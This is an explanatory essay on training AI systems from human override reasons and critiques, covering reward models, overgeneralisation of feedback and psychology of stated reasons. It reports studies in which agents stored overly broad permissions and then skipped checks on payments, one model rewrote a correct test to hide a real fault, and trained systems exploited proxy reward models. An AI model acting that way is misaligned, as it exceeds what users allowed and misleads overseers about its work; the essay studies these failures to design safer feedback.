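Reasons for a minority of the comparisons were nearly enough. In the two-task test, accuracy on picking was 78.3% with reasons on a quarter of the comparisons and 76.7% with reasons on half. Each figure is an average of only three runs, so the small drop is probably noise. This matters for overrides because reviewers will often leave the reason blank. Extra comparisons didn't make up for missing reasons on picking. With 2,000 comparisons per task, the model without reasons scored 69.3%, still below the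 73.3% that ReCouPLe scored with 200.

A program labelled every pair and supplied the reason, with no people involved. In the main colour test, the reason was always the same true sentence. When Hwang and colleagues used 16 different phrasings, such as "cube is bigger" and "smaller cube is not picked", accuracy rose slightly, to 86.7%. They also tried more varied reasons on a different set of robot tasks, where reasons raised accuracy from 54.7% to 66.3% on a task that the reward model hadn't trained on. A program chose those reasons too, by sampling from the features that had contributed most to the preferred movement's true reward. It sometimes named a secondary feature, as a person might, but it had direct access to the exact reward.

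The software company would need a contrast in its data similar to the opposite colours. For example, customers with open complaints might be mostly on the old price plan when the system proposes discounts, and mostly on the new plan when it proposes upgrades. If reviewers then give "open complaint" as the reason in both settings, ReCouPLe has a good chance of separating complaints from plans. If complaints always occur with the old plan, the network could put the plan along the arrow for "open complaint". Argument-based learning avoids this problem because its rules have to mention the complaint itself.

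### Reward models that write critiques

A generative reward model is a language model that compares two answers, writes a critique of them and then picks the better one. Developers usually train it by checking whether it picked the answer that people preferred. It can easily pick the right answer even when its critique is poor, because there are only two to choose from.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 20% to 30% of correct choices came with flawed critiques, even for leading models. The figure was 44% for one smaller reward model. In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model chose the right answer, but it praised that answer's structure and described both answers as factually correct. The human critic had preferred the same answer because the other contained historical errors.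 A system trained with that reward model might learn to organise its answers better and still get the history wrong.

To discourage this, Wang and colleagues give the reward model extra credit when its critique resembles a person's:

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it chooses the wrong answer} \\ 1 & \text{if it chooses the right answer with a different critique} \\ 1 + \lambda & \text{if it chooses the right answer with a similar critique} \end{cases}$$

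Here $\lambda$ is a number between 0 and 1. A badly formatted reply gets −1. Another language model extracts the main arguments from both critiques and measures how much they overlap. A sound critique that makes a different point from the person's therefore earns no extra credit, and it would also have counted as flawed in the figures above.

The human critique gave the checking model information that it couldn't supply for itself. GPT-5-mini judged 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled as sound or unsound. It judged 24 correctly when they asked it directly, and 42 when it compared each one with a human critique. In training, two small reward models that received the extra credit did consistently better than versions trained on the choices alone.

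Most collections of comparisons contain no critiques. Wang and colleagues therefore trained another model on the pairs with critiques and used it to predict the reward for the pairs without them. They found that this worked about as well as having a human critique for every pair.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, preserve more of what the person wrote. A language model breaks each human critique into key points, and a trained checker marks each point as covered, missing or wrong in the reward model's own critique. The score is

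$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}$$

where $m$ is the number of points covered correctly, $u$ the number missing and $e$ the number wrong. Suppose a reviewer criticises a draft to account C on three grounds: the customer has an open complaint, the draft contains no apology, and the discount is too large. A critique that mentions the complaint and the apology but leaves out the discount scores 0.8. One that mentions the first two and describes the discount as too small scores 0.67, so a false statement costs more than an omission.

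Li and colleagues used 12,000 comparisons with human critiques and 48,000 without. A model learns from the first group to predict which points a good critique should cover, then lists such points for the second group too. When the reward model chooses wrongly in every attempt at a comparison, it receives the listed points it missed or got wrong, but not the right choice, and tries again. Li and colleagues report better results than earlier methods, including Wang and colleagues', on all seven of their benchmarks.

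Only a fifth of the comparisons in that experiment had critiques. Together with the ReCouPLe result, this suggests that a company could ask for reasons on a sample of overrides and still use the overrides that have none. However, the approach depends on reasons that recur. A model trained on many comments about tone can predict what a reviewer would say about a new draft, but it couldn't predict that account A had closed for a holiday.

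The critiques in these two studies came from people whose job was to compare answers. *WildReward* (2026) instead trains reward models on feedback that users give during real conversations with AI systems, with no annotated comparisons. This feedback is closer to an override, because users are trying to get something done and comment only when an answer gives them a reason to. On standard benchmarks, the *WildReward* models matched or beat conventional reward models, including some that were many times larger.

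### Comments that keep a reward model accurate

To limit over-optimisation, in which the system learns to exploit its reward model, Ye and Benton use experts' comments to correct the reward model as training goes on. Their loop works roughly like this:

1. Train the system to score highly on a proxy, a reward model that stands in for the expert.
2. Stop after a set number of steps, or when the expert's own scores start to fall.
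3. Ask the expert to comment on some of the system's latest outputs.
4. Update the proxy, either by revising its grading prompt or by training it on the comments.
5. Continue training the system with the updated proxy.

The researchers ran the loop on two tasks. In one, Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and in the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI safety research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the experts. For comparison, the researchers trained each system directly on the expert's scores, which sometimes took about 100,000 graded outputs or more. Direct training raised the expert's average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for plans. This gain is called the performance gap, and the table shows how much of it each kind of proxy recovered.

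| Proxy | Stories | Plans |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 8% | 39% |
| Updated with a new grading guide in its prompt | Up to 35% | About 35% |
| Trained on 3,000 graded outputs, plus 1,500 at each update | About 80% | 100% |
| Trained on more graded outputs | 100% | 100% |

Changing the proxy's prompt helped with the stories but not with the plans, and almost all of the benefit came from the first update. Putting examples of the expert's grading in a shared prompt mostly failed. Ye and Benton also found that the outputs that the proxy graded least consistently, or where it disagreed most with the expert, were no more useful as examples than random ones. Training the proxy's weights was much more effective, although it took thousands of graded outputs.

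For the stories, Ye and Benton also trained a proxy on the expert's scores alone, with as much data as their largest run with comments. After every update, the system learned to exploit this proxy within 200 steps. The proxy trained on comments needed an update only every 800 steps. This is good evidence that the comments contained useful information that the scores didn't. But some of the difference may be because the proxy trained on comments wrote out its assessment before giving a score, while the other produced only a number.

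In another test, the researchers trained the proxy on the expert's comments without the scores. The proxy read the expert's comment on a story and then wrote its own assessment. The researchers discarded any assessment that mentioned the comment, then trained the proxy to write the remaining ones without seeing the comment. This method, called context distillation, changes the model's weights so that it no longer needs the help it was given in the prompt. It closed about 80% of the gap, as much as training on the comments and scores together. People often find it easier to say what is wrong with a story than to decide whether it deserves 62 or 67, so a company might not lose much by asking only for comments.

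These results come from two tasks, with one or two runs of each method. The experts were language models, which don't get tired and will write a long assessment of every story. Human reviewers would be less consistent and much slower. At 500 overrides a month, the software company would need six months to collect the first 3,000 comments, even if reviewers explained every rejection. By then the system might have changed and no longer make the mistakes described in the early comments.

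### Reasons written in advance

People give override reasons after the system has acted, but developers can also write reasons beforehand. Ye and Benton cite Constitutional AI, a method in which people write a list of principles and language models use it to produce training examples. The software company could write "Don't offer a discount to a customer with an open complaint, because it looks like an attempt to buy their silence" and generate a thousand invented customers to illustrate it.

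A manager can approve such a principle before training starts, and it covers customers the company hasn't met yet. But whoever writes it has to foresee the problem. The Boston hospitals' rule for patients on cyclosporine didn't account for eye drops until a doctor complained. Override reasons expose such gaps better, but they cover only decisions that somebody saw and rejected.

Reasons can also explain why a decision was right. Scheurer and colleagues distinguish such explanations from feedback, which describes how to improve an output, and note that earlier attempts to train text classifiers on explanations had mixed results. An explanation should be most useful when a system could have reached the right decision in several ways. Suppose the system now sends account C nothing. It may have learned to send nothing to customers with an unanswered complaint, or to send nothing to anyone on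 the old price plan. The comment "Right, they're still waiting for an answer to their complaint" would support the first rule, while a click on "accept" would support both. Luo and colleagues trained on comments about correct and incorrect answers together, so their experiments don't isolate the effect of comments about correct answers.

The company can also turn override reasons into principles. If several reviewers reject discounts because the customer has an open complaint, a manager can confirm that this is company policy, and developers can generate training examples from it. The examples should include customers whose complaints the company settled long ago and who should still receive offers. Otherwise the system may learn to withhold discounts from anyone who has ever complained. C3PO, another training method, tries to prevent this kind of overgeneralisation.

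## How far a reason should reach

In December, account A closes for Christmas. Its logins fall, the system proposes the discount email again, and the reviewer rejects it with the reason "they are closed until 2 January". A system could store at least three lessons from that reason. The table tests them on two later cases where the customer really is losing interest: account A in February, and account L, whose office stays open over Christmas.

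| Stored lesson | Account A's logins fall in February | Account L's logins fall in December |
|---|---|---|
| Never email account A about inactivity | Sends nothing (wrong) | Proposes the email (right) |
| Ignore every fall in logins in December | Proposes the email (right) | Sends nothing (wrong) |
| Treat account A's inactivity as expected until 2 January | Proposes the email (right) | Proposes the email (right) |

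All three lessons stop today's email, so the reviewer can't tell from the result which one the system stored. They differ in scope, which is the set of cases and the period a reason applies to. The first has no end date and the second covers every customer, so both lead to overgeneralisation, which is applying feedback to cases outside its scope.

Even the third lesson's exception can expire too early. Because 2 January 2027 is a Saturday, account A's staff probably won't log in before Monday the 4th. If the system adds up each week's logins on the following Monday, the total on 4 January will be close to zero. The exception will have expired by then, so the system will propose the email. The exception therefore has to cover any week that overlaps the closure, even if the system checks that week's logins after the closure ends.

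### Which customers, and for how long

A system has to settle who a reason covers and how long it lasts.

| Reason | Who it covers | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm seeing them tomorrow, I'll raise it then" | This one email | Once |
| "They are closed until 2 January" | Account A | Once, until a date |
| "It's a school, they're always quiet in summer" | All schools | July and August, every year |
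| "They have an open complaint" | Every customer | Permanently, but for each customer only until the company settles the complaint |

The reason about complaints has no fixed end date. It applies until the company settles the complaint, so the system needs a record of when each one is settled. Account A may close again next Christmas, but the dates may change, so a reminder to ask in December would be safer than an automatic exception. A reason may also apply to only some types of decision. A closed office is a good reason to hold back a discount, but the company should still send the invoice.

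Sometimes nobody knows when a reason will stop applying. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a puzzle game in which the horizontal controls reverse between levels. All three runs of Claude Opus 5 carried the fourth level's direction into the fifth, where it was wrong. One run corrected the stored value, carried the correction into the sixth level, and was wrong again. None of the three runs recorded that the direction needed checking at every level. If account A's contact is on leave with no return date, the company should store a date to check again.

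### C3PO

*RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of overgeneralisation from written feedback. Its training method, C3PO, teaches a language model where a piece of feedback applies and where it doesn't. One of the paper's examples is an instruction to answer specific Python coding questions with code alone.

1. GPT-4 lists categories of request in which the feedback might matter.
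2. For each category, GPT-4 writes requests inside the scope ("Write a basic Queue class in Python") and just outside it, such as a question about C++ libraries. Requests far outside it, such as one about the Haitian revolution, come from an existing dataset.
3. The original model answers every request. For those inside the scope, it also revises its answer to follow the feedback.
4. Training teaches the model to prefer the revised answers inside the scope and to keep its original answers everywhere else.

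For the lesson about complaints, the cases just outside the scope would be customers whose complaints the company has settled. The combined loss is

$$L_{\text{C3PO}} = L_{\text{DPO}}(D_{\text{in}}) + \lambda_1 L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{out}}) + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{near}})$$

Here $D_{\text{in}}$, $D_{\text{near}}$ and $D_{\text{out}}$ are the sets of requests and answers inside, just outside and far outside the scope. $L_{\text{DPO}}$ is the direct preference optimisation loss, which falls as the new model becomes more likely than the original to give the revised answer and less likely to give the unrevised one. $L_{\text{SFT}}$ is the average of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the new model's probability of giving the original answer $y$ to request $x$. If that probability falls from 0.5 to 0.25, $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$ rises from 0.69 to 1.39.

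The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how strongly training protects the old behaviour. Stephan and colleagues set $\lambda_1$ to 0.2. They found that raising $\lambda_2$ above 0.1 made the model follow the feedback much less, with little further reduction in overgeneralisation.

The researchers tested C3PO on Mistral-7B, a small open model, with 100 pieces of feedback. They wrote half of these and GPT-4 wrote the rest. Each piece came with 960 requests just outside its scope and 960 far outside it. They used a fifth of the requests in each category for testing. GPT-4 or a simple program then compared the new answers with the original model's. In the table, a score of 1 in the first column means the model followed the feedback much better than before. The second column measures change in either direction, so the ideal score is 0.

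| Method | Improvement where the feedback applies | Change where it doesn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback in the prompt | 0.677 | 0.503 |
| Feedback in the prompt, with reasoning about whether it applies | 0.402 | 0.246 |
| Context distillation, on cases inside the scope | 0.470 | 0.269 |
| Direct preference optimisation, on cases inside the scope | 0.326 | 0.517 |
| C3PO | 0.563 | 0.150 |

The paper's abstract reports that C3PO reduced overgeneralisation by 30% compared with putting the feedback in the prompt. Overgeneralisation fell from 0.503 to 0.150, a drop of 70%, or 35 points on a 100-point scale, so the "30%" probably refers to points. C3PO also lost about a sixth of the improvement where the feedback did apply.

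The fourth row shows the risk of training only on overrides. When the model had preference training only on cases where the feedback applied, its behavior changed more in cases where the feedback didn't apply than it improved in cases where it did. C3PO adds examples where the model's behavior should stay the same, which the company's override log lacks.

However, the feedback in this experiment usually specified where it applied, as in "be more concise when emailing my boss". C3PO helps a model stay within such a limit, but it can't identify a limit that the reviewer never mentioned. Like other kinds of training, it is also suited only to lessons that should last.

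### What current models get wrong

Today's models are far more capable than Mistral-7B, but they still overgeneralise. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, let AI agents write their own notes during harmless tasks and then gave them new tasks where those notes should not have mattered. In one experiment, the agent did a small coding chore, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking. The researchers rated 599 of the resulting notes, and 93% recorded broader permission than the user had given. One read, in part, "Does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

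The agents then faced simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing where a company sends a large payment. When they had no notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without the necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, the rate was 66% to 81% for Sonnet 4.6 and 35% to 58% for Opus 4.7.

Liang and colleagues separate two ways for this to happen. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the situations to which the original instruction applies, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ those that the stored note covers. The agent overgeneralises while writing if

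$$\mathrm{sc}(m) \setminus \mathrm{sc}(H) \neq \emptyset$$

which means that the note covers at least one situation outside the instruction's scope. "Never email account A about inactivity" is an example. An agent can also overgeneralise while reading. If the note correctly gives 2 January as the end date and the system still ignores account A in February, the note isn't to blame.

Keeping the original words helps with the first problem. Agents usually took fewer unsafe actions when they had the full transcript instead of their own notes, though the rate was still 10% to 60%. The difference was greater in another experiment, where agents first repaired outdated software tests and then encountered a correct test that had caught a real fault. Sonnet 5 rewrote that test to hide the fault in 82% of attempts when it had its own notes, compared with 1% when it had the transcripts. The company should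 therefore store the reviewer's sentence beside any lesson a model draws from it. Liang and colleagues designed their scenarios to provoke failures and tested mostly Claude models, so the rates don't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models leave out a user's preferences where they don't belong, such as a taste for jokes in a letter to a court clerk. GPT-5.2 wrongly applied such preferences 41% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 86%. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in two other models made them apply more preferences, both rightly and wrongly. A prompt telling the model to apply only suitable preferences worked better, cutting the error rate to 13% for Gemini 3 Pro and 22% for GPT-5.2, while correct use fell by less than four percentage points. Newer models have replaced both, but the instruction is easy to try.

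One cause may be that models tend to reuse whatever is in the prompt. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes a user who likes lively gatherings and asks about a moody cat. Words such as "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer until the researchers added the irrelevant preference to the prompt.

Models also apply feedback too narrowly. In an example from *Know It, Act on It* (2026), a system learns of a user's peanut allergy while polishing an email, then ignores the allergy when it recommends a Thai dish. The best systems in that study acted appropriately on no more than two-thirds of the preferences they remembered.

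*MemCalib* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models give remembered facts too much or too little influence on their answers. It marked each fact as one to ignore, one that should have limited influence, or one that should control part of the answer. GPT-5.6 Sol gave at least one fact too much influence in 53% of its answers and too little in 36%. It used every fact correctly in 28%. Ordinary training methods tended to reduce one error and increase the other. The researchers had turned off the models' extended reasoning, which may have affected the results.

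These results suggest that the company should test every new lesson both on cases it should change and on cases it shouldn't. After storing the lesson about schools, an engineer can check that it stops the email to a quiet school in July but not in March.

Writing down the conditions also seems to help. *COUNTERMEM* (Pu, Tang and Zhang, 2026) stores each correction with the conditions under which it applies. For example, a database query for people "at least 18" may wrongly leave out those who are exactly 18. Including them fixes that query but would be wrong for one about people "strictly above 18". On look-alike tasks such as the second query, stored corrections made the result worse 11.8% of the time, and 34.2% of the time when the researchers removed the conditions from the records.

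That is good evidence for a scope field, at least where a program can check the answers. *After the Fix* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares specific conditions with a general reminder to check whether a lesson applies. If the reminder worked equally well, the benefit would come from making the model more cautious.

### Asking, inferring or starting narrow

Asking the reviewer is the most direct way to find the scope. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering specific alternatives where possible, because they take less effort than free text. After she types "they're always quiet in summer", the system could offer "this account", "all schools" and "everyone", followed by "this summer" and "every summer". Choosing might add ten seconds to each reason, and she may not know the answer if she has dealt with only one school.

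The system can often infer the scope from her words. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns corrections into rules with a scope, conditions and exceptions. The software treats "be detailed this time" as a temporary exception and "from now on, be more detailed" as a lasting change. If the scope is still unclear after the software searches the conversation, it creates no rule.

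On one benchmark with simulated users, GPT-5.6 Luna broke at least one applicable preference in 34.7% of rounds with TellOnce and 73.6% with the best rival system. Part of the gain came from checking the model's work and asking for revisions, since the rate was 49.8% when the model received the same selected rules as plain text. But this measure counts only failures to follow applicable preferences, so it doesn't show whether TellOnce applied preferences too widely.

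Letting the model infer how far a reason applies takes none of the reviewer's time, but a wrong guess may go unnoticed. A model should interpret "They are closed until 2 January" correctly, because it refers to a customer and gives a date. In "Schools don't need this", the word "this" could mean the discount, the season or the product.

The third approach is to start with the narrowest plausible scope and widen it later. The reason given for account B would at first cover only that account, and the reviewer would have to reject emails to other schools until someone widened the scope. With 19 other schools and ten seconds per rejection, that would take about three minutes. At Christmas, though, 300 customers might close at once, and rejecting 300 emails would take 50 minutes.

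Let $p$ be the probability that the wider scope is right, $C_n$ the cost of starting narrow when it is, and $C_w$ the cost of starting wide when it isn't. Starting wide is better only if

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_n}$$

Suppose the three minutes cost the company $2, and a mistaken rule about schools would lose it $500 in business. The system should then apply the reason broadly from the start only if it is more than 99.6% sure that the broad reading is right. For a preference about tone, where either mistake takes a few seconds of editing to fix, 50% would be enough.

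It is also easier to notice when a lesson is too narrow than when it is too broad. If the lesson covers too few schools, the reviewer sees another pointless email and rejects it, but if it covers too many, she sees no sign of the mistake. The company also can't count on people to look through stored lessons and correct them. In a small trial of *Habermolt* (2026), a platform where AI agents join discussions on behalf of their users, users never revised 82% of the opinions their agents contributed. Some of those opinions were presumably fine, but the researchers still concluded that designers should aim to make corrections unnecessary.

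The company can combine the three approaches. The system infers the scope when the reviewer's words make it clear and otherwise applies the reason to one account at first. When she gives the same reason for a second school, the system asks whether it holds for all schools. By then she has seen two examples, and her answer will save more work.

### When reasons conflict

In July the reviewer rejects an email to a school because "they're on holiday, leave them alone". A colleague who handles renewals finds another school that the system has decided not to email. He overrides that decision because "schools choose next year's software in July, so we should write now".

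They may disagree less than it seems. Her reason is about why logins fall, and his is about schools whose contracts are ending. If the system records the scope of each reason, the two conflict only for a school whose logins have fallen and whose contract ends soon. There are four common ways to decide such a case.

| Method | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The newest reason wins | Facts that change, such as an office reopening | The rule changes whenever the other person works a shift |
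| The more senior person wins | Goals and company policy | A director overrules someone who spoke to the customer yesterday |
| The narrower reason wins | Exceptions to a general rule | Neither reason is narrower, or the narrower one is out of date |
| Someone decides | Disagreements about what the company wants | Decisions wait, and people tire of being asked |

Relying on the newest reason works poorly when a fact can change back, as with the reversing controls in the puzzle game. If "open" replaces "closed" in account A's record, the system loses the closure dates, which it still needs to compare January's logins with earlier weeks. Storing both facts with their dates avoids the conflict.

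One reason is narrower than another if it covers only some of the other's cases. "Email a school in July if it has exported its records" is narrower than "don't email schools in July", so it should take precedence for the schools it covers. But "schools in July" and "customers whose contracts are ending" overlap without either containing the other, so preferring the narrower reason can't settle the two reviewers' dispute. Under a system of precedents, the colleague could depart from her decision because he has named a consideration that nobody had weighed.

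TellOnce combines several of these methods. A new correction can revise or replace an old rule, an exception stays attached to the rule it modifies, and the software removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it. The user's current instruction overrides any stored rule. These defaults are sensible for one person, but a company also needs to know whose instruction counts. Zhou and colleagues tested changes to rules mainly in small, controlled checks, not over long periods in which users kept changing their minds.

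Some conflicts have no correct answer, and *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) introduces a benchmark for them.

The right way to settle a conflict between reasons depends on the kind of reason. If the reasons rest on conflicting facts, the company should check the evidence and dates, because a senior reviewer can still be wrong about whether a customer's office is open. If one reason is an exception to the other, the narrower one should usually apply. If two reviewers prefer different tones, the system can keep both preferences and apply each to that reviewer's own drafts. If they disagree about the company's goals, someone with authority over both has to decide.

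The dispute over schools is partly factual, since the company can check when schools renewed in past years. If many renewed in July, a manager still has to decide whether to send them a discount. Until she does, the system can put each affected email in the reviewer's queue with both reasons attached.

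## When the stated reason is wrong

A reason that applies broadly changes decisions about customers nobody has looked at, so a wrong reason can do more damage than a wrong click. Suppose the reviewer rejects the discount email to account M and gives a reason. It can be wrong in four ways.

| What is wrong | What happened with account M | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| The fact is false | She writes "closed this week", but the office reopened on Monday | To ignore a customer who may be leaving |
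| She doesn't know what moved her | She writes "discount too big", but she was tired, and that morning she approved the same discount for similar customers | To cut discounts that she would normally approve |
| The reason is convenient | She picks "open complaint" because she had no time to read the draft | To blame a complaint that played no part |
| The reason is true but shouldn't count | She writes that she doesn't trust people from the owner's country, and she means it | To treat customers differently by nationality |

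A reviewer can make a good decision but give a false reason for it. If account M was going to renew anyway, the reviewer saved the company the cost of a discount, even if her stated reason was false. An engineer who discovers that a reason is false should therefore stop the system from using it, but shouldn't assume that the email should have been sent.

### What people know about their own judgements

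Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argue in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often can't report what influenced their judgements. In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason. When the researchers asked directly whether position had mattered, nearly everyone said no.

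Nisbett and Wilson argue that people asked for a reason pick a cause that sounds plausible instead of recalling how they decided. The knit of a stocking sounds like a more plausible reason for choosing it than its place on a table.

The same article describes an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows that tested this idea. Women read a file about an applicant for a counselling job. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant had superb academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Their accounts matched the true effects very well for intelligence (a correlation of 0.94), but hardly at all for sympathy (0.14), flexibility (0.11) or liking (−0.31). People who guessed the effects of such details without seeing the file did about as well as the readers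 on all four ratings.

These correlations are rough because they compare only five details. Critics also objected to the statistical tests, and a reanalysis of the experiment found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own mental processes. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish.

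*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, argues that sceptics have confused the process of deciding with its psychological causes, and that introspection concerns only the process. This may answer the sceptics, but it doesn't help the software company much, because an engineer who wants to change later decisions needs to know the cause.

Experts explain their judgements somewhat more accurately than shoppers do. Nisbett and Wilson discuss a review of studies, mostly of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers, that compared the weight people said they gave each factor with the weights that best fitted their actual judgements. Every study that allowed the comparison found serious discrepancies, but almost all found some agreement too. Nisbett and Wilson attribute the agreement to training, because these experts had learned explicit rules about what should count. If they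 are right, the reviewer can probably report accurately that she followed the company's policy on complaints, but her explanation of why the draft to account D felt wrong is less reliable.

Account A's closure is a different sort of reason. Nisbett and Wilson distinguish mental processes from private facts, which a person can know almost for certain, and "Maria told me they're shut until the 14th" is a private fact. The reviewer could still be wrong about why she rejected the email, since she might have rejected it anyway because she was in a hurry. But a closed office is a good reason not to send the email whatever her motive, so the company only needs to check that the office was closed.

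### Explaining choices they never made

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. In three of the 15 pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had just rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 switches at once, or no more than 26% including those they mentioned only later.

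Some people justified their choice by a feature that only the face they had not picked had. For example, someone who had picked a blonde woman might say they liked her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of switched and real choices. A company therefore can't expect false reasons to sound vague or hesitant.

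The effect, which the researchers call choice blindness, extends beyond faces. *Magic at the Marketplace* (Hall, 2010) reports a similar trick with jam and tea, in which shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches. Even when the jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

Researchers disagree about whether people fail to notice the switch. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, found that people's pupils widened after every kind of switch, including those they didn't report. They conclude that people detect the switch but hesitate to mention it. Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025), in *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, found in three experiments that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed less reliable. But Johansson told the British Psychological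 Society's Digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled out fear of speaking up. *Choice blindness in financial decision making* also cites work in which many people missed the switch even after researchers allowed for attention, engagement and social effects. Wider pupils don't prove that someone consciously noticed the switch, so the question remains open.

Both explanations are a problem for a system that rewrites the reviewer's reason and asks her to confirm it. If she confirms a mistake, either because she misses it or because she is reluctant to contradict the software, the wrong reason goes into the record. She would probably notice if the system replaced "office closed" with "old price plan", because she knows why she rang Maria and has more at stake than someone comparing photographs. She could more easily miss "until the 24th" in place of "until the 14th".

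The company can measure how reliable her confirmations are by occasionally showing her a wrong version of her own reason and checking whether she corrects it. It can then restore her original words. If she catches only four out of 20 wrong versions, her confirmations are very weak evidence that a recorded reason is accurate.

### When giving a reason changes the judgement

Asking for reasons may also make people's judgements worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who had analysed the reasons for their preferences agreed less with the experts than students who hadn't. A second study, in which 243 students chose college courses, had a similar result. According to JoVE's *Thinking Too Much Impairs Decision-Making*, the researchers suggest that looking for reasons drew the students' attention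 to features that were easy to notice but irrelevant.

The jam study was small, and agreement with experts is a debatable standard for what people should like. In later work, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) accept that people who change their minds after thinking about their reasons may be better informed, but argue that the change can also do harm.

Goodwin's forecasters, by contrast, became more accurate when they had to record their reasons. But unlike the jam tasters, who had only their own impressions, they had a sound statistical forecast to fall back on.

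Asking the reviewer how she knows that account A is closed should therefore do no harm, but asking her what is wrong with the draft to account D is riskier. She may blame the exclamation marks because they are easy to point to, even if the real problem is that the email takes three paragraphs to get to the offer. Once she has given that reason, she may start rejecting drafts for their punctuation. The company can reduce the risk by recording her verdict before it asks for a reason, and by accepting "I can't say" as an answer.

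### Approvals that are not endorsements

An approval can also mislead, because approving may be the safest choice for the reviewer. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, give the example of a judge whose software recommends jail. If the judge releases the defendant and the defendant commits a crime, people will blame the judge for ignoring the software. The judge may therefore follow the recommendation despite having good private reasons to think the defendant is safe.

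Their model applies to the discount emails too. Let $p$ be the reviewer's estimate of the chance that a customer will leave unless the company sends the email. If the system has proposed the email, she rejects it only if

$$p \le \frac{c_I}{c_I + c_{II} + \Delta_{II}}$$

Here $c_I$ is the cost of an unnecessary discount, $c_{II}$ is the cost of losing a customer whom the email would have kept, and $\Delta_{II}$ is the extra harm to her personally if she overrules the system and the customer leaves. Suppose an unnecessary discount costs $100 and a lost customer costs $400. If $\Delta_{II}$ is zero, she rejects the email whenever the risk is 20% or less. If being blamed for the loss feels as bad to her as losing $500, the threshold falls to 10%.

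For a customer with a 15% risk, withholding the email has an expected cost of $60 and sending it $85, so the company would be better off if she rejected it. She approves it anyway. A system that learns from her clicks will set the risk threshold for discounts at 10%, when it should be 20%.

McLaughlin and Spiess prove that as the personal burden of going against a recommendation rises, people follow it at least as often, and the results stay the same or get worse. In some settings, people would do better with no recommendation at all. This is a theoretical result, but the paper also cites a study of bail decisions in which recommendations changed how judges weighed risks. The child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County imposes a similar burden by requiring a supervisor's approval to go against a high score.

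The same pressure makes overrides more informative, because if rejecting a proposal is unpleasant, the reviewer will do it only when she is fairly sure. Her rejections therefore deserve more weight than her approvals. She may also give whichever reason is easiest to defend under pressure. None of the psychological experiments above measured that effect, and Nisbett and Wilson designed most of their studies so that people would have little motive to protect their self-esteem.

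McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that the software should less often make the recommendation that is hard to overrule, and should show "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain. The company could also ask the reviewer for her opinion on a few accounts before she sees the system's proposal. If she approves far more emails when she sees the proposal first, she is probably deferring to the system on some of them, although she may also be learning from it.

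### Checking the fact

A reason is easiest to test when it states a fact. The company can ring account A, look for an out-of-office reply, or wait to see whether logins recover after 17 August. Checking every fact would take too long, so the company should start with those that affect many customers or expensive decisions. For example, it should check a claim that schools renew in July before a claim that a single office is closed for a week.

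This check can't show that a true fact was the real reason. The complaint that the reviewer picked for account M may well exist, even though she chose it only to save time. The check also can't detect a prejudice that rests on an accurate fact, such as the owner's nationality, or verify an impression such as "sounded fed up" unless somebody recorded the call.

### Comparing the reason with other decisions

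If a reason is sincere and general, it should fit the reviewer's other decisions. Suppose she often rejects discounts and says it is because the customer pays late. Over six months she has seen 40 late payers, 20 of them from one country. She rejected discounts for 15 of those 20 and for only three of the other 20. If late payment were the whole explanation and the two groups were otherwise alike, the chance of a gap this large would be less than one in a thousand.

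The gap shows that "pays late" is an incomplete reason, and that a system which learned it as a general rule would make decisions the reviewer doesn't make. It doesn't prove prejudice, because customers from that country may have owed more money or paid later than the rest. An engineer should compare customers with similar debts before drawing a conclusion.

Nisbett and Wilson propose a useful control, which is to check whether an expert's stated weights match her judgements better than a colleague's guess at those weights does. The company could show a second reviewer the details of account C and ask him why his colleague rejected the email. If he also says "open complaint", she may just be giving the obvious explanation, though that is often right. He couldn't have guessed that Maria had rung about a holiday, so that reason must have come from somewhere else.

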